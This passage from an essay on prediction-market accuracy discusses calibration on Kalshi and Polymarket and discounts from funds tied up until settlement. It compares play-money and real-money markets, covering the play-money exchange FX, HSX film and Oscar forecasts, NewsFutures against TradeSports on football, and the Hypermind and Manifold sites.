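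Recent data from the real-money exchanges Kalshi and Polymarket fit this. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 353 million trades on the two exchanges and estimated a slope b such that the true odds of an event are roughly the market's odds raised to the power b. A slope of 1 means good calibration, and a higher slope means prices are too close to 0.5. On Kalshi, the slope averaged 0.99 in the last hour of trading and 1.32 more than a month before the close. At 1.32, a price of 0.70 corresponds to a true frequency of about 0.75, and a price of 0.20 to about 0.14.

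In *Makers and Takers*, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) likewise found that Kalshi prices became more accurate as closing approached and that cheap contracts won far less often than buyers needed to break even.

Tied-up funds cannot explain all of this, because Le found that political prices were too close to 50% even in the last hour (a slope of 1.34), when funds are tied up only briefly. The effect also depended on the contract's subject, and entertainment prices did not show it even more than a month out (a slope of 0.96). None of Le's six categories is science or technology.

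The clearest evidence that delay lowers prices comes from contracts whose outcome is hardly in doubt. Gebele and Matthes (2026), in *When Certainty Is Not Worth It*, give the example of a Polymarket contract on whether Jesus Christ would return in 2025, where NO traded at around $0.96 for months. They modeled a price as a probability multiplied by a discount for delay, and estimated the discount from contracts that stayed above 0.90 for at least a week. Near-certain contracts traded lower the further away settlement was, and the discount accounted for roughly 48% to 88% of that pattern. The lower end of the range may be safer, because they excluded contracts that later reversed sharply, including some where traders had been right to doubt the outcome.

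Paying interest on traders' funds seems to reduce discounts. Gebele and Matthes report that Polymarket introduced a 4% reward on some long-dated positions and that Kalshi pays a yield on traders' collateral, and their comparison of the platforms is consistent with this effect.

Only part of this applies to FX. A Polymarket trader can withdraw dollars and buy government bonds, but FX dollars could only be used within the game. Players who tied up funds in a long-term claim gave up only the chance to profit from other claims, which mattered most to skilled players with many ideas and little left to stake. Players who were no longer short of funds might have accepted almost any return. The prices of O'Connor's date claims suggest that many did, since they implied returns of only about 1.5% and 0.6% a year. The 1.5% column in the table is therefore probably closer to how FX worked than the 5%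 column. O'Connor also counted the five-cent discount as the player's entire gain, which suggests, but does not prove, that FX paid no interest on staked funds.

Other drawbacks of waiting may be larger with play money. Players betting in 2001 on an outcome in 2025 could not brag about being right until then, and they could reasonably doubt that the game, or their interest in it, would last that long.

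The same problem has appeared on Manifold, a later play-money site. *Problems and Solutions to Long term Prediction Markets* (2024) describes a market there that priced the chance of AI wiping out humanity before 2030 at 30%, and attributes the figure to locked-up funds. Buying NO at 0.70 in 2023 would have earned under 6% a year. Nobody could have collected on a YES, which makes the price even harder to interpret than that of the moon base.

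FX's administrator, Ken Kittlitz, seems to have noticed that prices were pulled toward the middle. Sampathkumar cites a 1999 piece on longshot bias, which apparently called the pattern "50 cent bias". This is probably the article about running the game that Kittlitz (1999), in *Status of Idea Futures Project*, told a mailing list he had written for Extropy Online. The theory of tied-up funds predicts this bias, but ordinary misjudgement of small probabilities would also produce it. Separating the two explanations would require FX prices recorded at several horizons for many claims, and scored analyses of FX beyond the 161 claims and these ten are hard to find.

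## Did other play-money markets do as well, and does real money help?

In films, awards and football, play-money markets forecast about as well as the real-money markets or other good forecasts they were compared with. In one study, real-money markets were clearly better at forecasting daily moves of the Dow Jones index and a small mix of other events. None of these head-to-head comparisons used questions about technology that take a long time to resolve, the kind FX struggled with.

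### Films and awards

On HSX, every new player gets 2 million Hollywood dollars (H$) to trade "movie stocks". A movie stock pays H$1 for every million dollars the film takes at the US box office in its first four weekends of wide release, so a price of H$75 is a forecast of $75 million (Gruca, Berg and Cipriano, 2008, *Incentive and Accuracy Issues in Movie Prediction Markets*). Pennock told Discover that HSX prices had a 94% correlation with actual takings.

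High correlations are easy to get with films. Takings range from hundreds of thousands of dollars to hundreds of millions, so anyone who can tell a blockbuster from an art-house film is most of the way there. Goel, Reeves and colleagues (2010), in *Prediction Without Markets*, compared HSX with a model that had only two inputs: the number of screens a film opened on and the number of Yahoo searches for it in the week before. They used 97 films and measured errors in the natural logarithm of opening-weekend takings. The typical (root mean squared) error was 0.65 for HSX and 0.69 for the model, so HSX was off by a factor of about 1.9 and the model by a factor of about 2.0. Predicting the average for every film gave an error of 1.90, which is a measure of how much the films varied. The correlation between forecast and outcome is then roughly

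√(1 − (error / 1.90)²)

or 0.94 for HSX and 0.93 for the model. Two easily collected numbers would have earned almost the same headline figure. Pennock was a co-author of this paper too.

HSX prices also had a consistent bias. In *Predicting box office with and without markets*, McKenzie (2013) looked at 141 films released in 2007 and found that prices were too high for those that earned little and too low for those that earned a lot. The bias was larger in the Derby, a web game in which players just submitted their estimates, so trading seems to have improved on plain averaging.

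HSX also sold options on award nominees. Pennock and colleagues found that in the 2000 Oscar, Emmy and Grammy markets, nominees priced at around H$10 won about twice as often as those at H$5. They found similar results in other price ranges. This is good evidence that the prices separated likely winners from unlikely ones.

The most quoted result is from the 2000 Oscars. According to *Trading the Oscars* (Lahart 2003), the Wall Street Journal persuaded 356 of the Academy's 5,607 members to reveal at least some of their votes. The Journal correctly predicted five of the six main winners, missing Best Actor. HSX got all six right, along with both screenplay awards, but its forecasts of the main awards differed from the Journal's only on Best Actor, which was a tight race.

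HSX did less well in some other years. Its favourites won six of eight awards in 2001, according to Discover. According to the exchange's own blog, they won six of eight at the 88th ceremony (*AwardOptions on the Oscars*) and seven of eight at the 95th (a later post). Lahart printed the HSX favourites for six awards twelve days before the 2003 ceremony, and four of them won. These counts don't test the market's probabilities, because a favourite priced at 0.35 counts the same as one priced at 0.95.

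To compare games with expert opinion, Pennock and colleagues compared HSX's Oscar forecasts with those of film columnists. One year's Oscars are a small sample. If HSX gave a surprise winner a 30% chance and a columnist gave it 10%, that award alone would change the difference between their average logarithmic scores over eight awards by 0.14.

Pennock and colleagues also looked for arbitrage (riskless profit from inconsistent prices) on HSX. Suppose exactly one of five nominees will win, and each nominee's security pays 1 if that nominee wins. If the five prices add up to 1.10, a player who sells one of each collects 1.10, pays out 1, and keeps 0.10 whoever wins. They found that large gaps disappeared over time, although players earned only play money by closing them. But consistent prices can still be useless as forecasts. If all five nominees are priced at 0.2, there is no arbitrage, but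 the prices don't show who is more likely to win.

Formula One Pick Six, the third game, was a prediction contest with no market. Pennock and colleagues combined the players' entries into forecasts and found that these predicted race results well. An interested crowd can apparently forecast well without trading, as long as someone combines its opinions sensibly.

### Why FX had the harder questions

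Films and races come round every week or two, journalists cover them closely, and players soon find out whether they were right. Partly for these reasons, Servan-Schreiber, Wolfers and colleagues (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, chose American football to compare play and real money. They collected results from 208 games in 14 weeks, whereas FX had taken six years to produce the 161 settled claims in the 2001 test.

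Frequent results make it easier to tell which players are reliable. A player who is right 60% of the time on even-money bets needs about 100 bets to stand out clearly from someone who is guessing. That takes about seven weeks at the pace of the football season, but would take nearly four years at the pace of those 161 claims, even for a player who bet on every one.

Players of the film and sports games could also draw on a lot of public information, such as screen counts, team records and bookmakers' odds. FX players had to do more of the forecasting themselves, with less outside information to correct them along the way. For example, nobody published odds on whether a particular wave generator would survive its first year.

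### Play money against real money

For each football game, Servan-Schreiber and colleagues recorded the price of the last trade before noon on game day at TradeSports, a real-money betting exchange in Ireland, and at NewsFutures, a play-money site. About 100 people traded a typical game on NewsFutures, and bets on TradeSports averaged $7,530 per contract. The researchers also entered both sets of prices in ProbabilityFootball, a contest in which 1,947 people gave probabilities for the same games.

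| Forecast | Brier score | Logarithmic score | Contest rank after 14 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsFutures (play money) | 0.218 | −0.631 | 11th |
| TradeSports (real money) | 0.219 | −0.631 | 12th |
| Average of contestants | 0.227 | −0.649 | 39th |
| Always 0.5 | 0.250 | −0.693 | |

Both markets were well calibrated. TradeSports favourites had an average price of 0.651 and won about 65% of their games, while NewsFutures favourites averaged 0.656 and won 67%.

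The tie is fairly precise because the two markets' prices differed by only 3.4 points on average, so luck affected both almost equally. By a rough calculation, the test would probably have detected an advantage of more than about 0.012 in the logarithmic score. But neither market beat a coin toss by more than about 0.06 on that score, so real money could have added little accuracy.

Goel and colleagues show that football leaves little room to improve on a simple forecast. One of their rules started with the home team's usual 58% chance of winning and added half the difference between the two teams' recent winning percentages. Over thousands of games, its predictions of the final points difference were only 3% less accurate than the Las Vegas betting market's, and an average of contestants' forecasts was only 1% less accurate. In baseball, the market and the simple rule had the same error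 to two decimal places across 19,633 games. If a rule this crude nearly matches a market in which gamblers bet over $1 billion a year, two good markets are bound to have similar accuracy.

Goel and colleagues accept that small gains in accuracy matter to gamblers and that markets may react faster to news. They doubt that a few percentage points would change many business or policy decisions, though they tested only sports and films.

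NewsFutures also gave its richest players a material incentive, since they could bid their play money in monthly auctions for prizes worth a few hundred dollars, while FX dollars bought nothing. Servan-Schreiber ran NewsFutures, so he had an interest in the result.

Rosenbloom and Notz (2005) compared real-money and play-money markets on more subjects. According to Gruca and colleagues' summary of the results, real-money markets were significantly more accurate on whether the Dow Jones index would rise or fall that day. They were also better on a small set of other events, including tennis, golf and politics. The two kinds of market did not differ significantly on baseball, basketball and hockey.

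Rosenbloom and Notz suggested that players in both kinds of market can copy bookmakers' odds on team sports, while people who know more than others about another subject trade in real-money markets, where their knowledge earns money. This fits the results for baseball, but less obviously those for tennis and golf, since bookmakers offer odds on them too. The Dow result may have more to do with speed. The right price changes by the minute during a trading day, and people have little reason to keep correcting the market's price for play money. Slow corrections would matter much less for a claim with five years to run.

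Gruca and colleagues tested whether real money also did better on films. They compared HSX with the real-money Iowa Electronic Markets on 19 films released between 1998 and 2007, using prices from the night before opening. Iowa traders bet on ranges of takings, such as $90 million to $100 million, so the researchers fitted a normal distribution to the prices to get a single forecast. They divided each error by the average of the forecast and the actual takings.

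The mean error was 0.31 on HSX, which uses play money, and 0.41 in Iowa, which uses real money, but the difference was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.067). Two films, *Tears of the Sun* and *The Fountain*, account for two-thirds of the gap. Before *Tears of the Sun* opened, Iowa traders gave it an 87% chance of taking more than $60 million, but it took $41 million. On the simpler question of which range would pay out, Iowa was right on ten films and HSX on nine.

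These results don't isolate the effect of money. Only people with a university affiliation could trade in Iowa's film markets, while HSX had over 1.5 million registered players. In about half of the Iowa markets, all the traders were students using $5 or $10 that the organisers had given them. Gruca had told Lahart in 2003 that Iowa matched HSX with far fewer traders because its traders used real cash. Real money may well have made up for having fewer traders, but 19 films are too few to confirm it.

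### Does play wealth gather with skilled traders?

Servan-Schreiber and colleagues thought play money might have an advantage of its own. A trader's influence on a real-money exchange depends partly on wealth from a salary or an inheritance, but play-money traders can get rich only by forecasting well. Some NewsFutures players had built up 20,000 times their starting allowance.

If wealth keeps moving to better forecasters, a play-money market should become more accurate with age. Gruca and colleagues looked for this improvement in HSX's opening-weekend forecasts for 568 films, using the same measure of error as before.

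| Year | Mean error |
|---|---|
| 1999 | 0.374 |
| 2000 | 0.295 |
| 2001 | 0.331 |
| 2002 | 0.363 |

HSX's forecasts improved in 2000, but by 2002 their accuracy had fallen almost to its starting level. The researchers attribute this to newcomers diluting the influence of skilled players. HSX had 350,000 registered traders in 1999 and more than a million by May 2003, each of whom started with H$2 million. Another possibility is that wealth moved to skilled players mostly before 1999, since HSX opened in 1996. So wealth may still reach skilled players, but the study shows that any benefit was too small to improve HSX's forecasts over those four years.

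### Hypermind and Manifold

Two analyses from 2026 cover questions closer to those on FX. *Hypermind's Prediction Market Accuracy Is at Par With Polymarket and Kalshi* (Servan-Schreiber, 2026) analyses 1,141 settled markets on Hypermind, a play-money site that opened in 2014. It is a company's report on its own product, but it links to the trades and outcomes so others can check them.

Halfway through a market's life, Hypermind's average Brier score was 0.119. After an adjustment to match Hypermind's mix of topics, Polymarket scored 0.155 and Kalshi 0.151. Servan-Schreiber claims only rough parity, because the three sites seldom asked the same question and the scores for the other two come from just 259 and 183 markets.

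The scoring also favours Hypermind somewhat. About 39% of its markets had three or more outcomes, and Servan-Schreiber scored each outcome as a separate yes-or-no question. With five outcomes, someone who knows nothing and gives each a probability of 0.2 scores 0.16, compared with 0.25 for giving each side of a two-way question 0.5. The scoring method probably doesn't explain the whole gap, since Hypermind's two-outcome markets had an average score of about 0.125 over their lifetimes.

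Hypermind also beat its base rate. Of its yes-or-no markets, 38% ended in yes, so a constant price of 0.38 would have scored about 0.24. Hypermind averaged 0.11, although that includes the last days of each market, when the answer was often nearly known.

Hypermind's parity with real-money exchanges is encouraging for play money in politics, but less so for FX, because about 70% of Hypermind's markets were on elections and geopolitics and only 4%, or around 45 markets, were on science, technology and health. Hypermind also pays its best traders a few thousand euros a year in total, so its results are stronger evidence that traders don't have to risk their own money than that reputation alone is enough to motivate them.

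Manifold is more like FX, because its users write the questions and many are about science and technology. The pseudonymous blogger Expertium (2026), in *Are Manifold prediction markets well-calibrated?*, collected the prices of settled yes-or-no markets at three stages. Three days after opening, prices were about 8 percentage points too high on average. The error was 6 points at the midpoint and 1 point three days before settlement. The early errors are consistent with Hanson's suspicion that play-money odds are too optimistic.

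Expertium also calculated a skill score:

skill = 1 − Brier score / (b(1 − b))

where b is again the base rate, here for each topic. A score of 0 means that prices were no better than that base rate, and 1 is perfect.

| Topic | Markets | Skill 3 days after opening | Skill at midpoint | Skill 3 days before settlement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US politics | 6,146 | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.67 |
| Science | 1,291 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.64 |
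| Technology | 5,394 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| American football (NFL) | 1,417 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.34 |
| Mathematics | 400 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| New Year's resolutions for 2024 | 6,082 | −0.28 | 0.14 | 0.75 |

Prices in science and technology markets became far more accurate as settlement approached, much as FX prices did. In markets that took about a year to settle, prices a few days after opening were hardly more accurate than the base rate.

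These figures are provisional. Expertium left out markets that lasted less than a week or had fewer than three traders, and a reader pointed out that nobody could have known either fact when the early prices were set. Expertium agreed and decided to take the post down for revision. Leaving out short markets could exaggerate the optimism, because it removes events that happened within days of the market opening. The New Year's resolution markets probably added to it too, since only 16% of them ended in yes, and people's hopes for their own self-discipline are a poor guide to how they price a new technology.

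Early prices on long questions were also a weak point for the market that Atanasov (2017) studied in a two-season forecasting tournament. The market beat a simple average of probabilities that people submitted directly. But team forecasts beat the market once the researchers gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good track records, and corrected the combined probabilities for bias. The teams' advantage was largest at the start of long-running questions.
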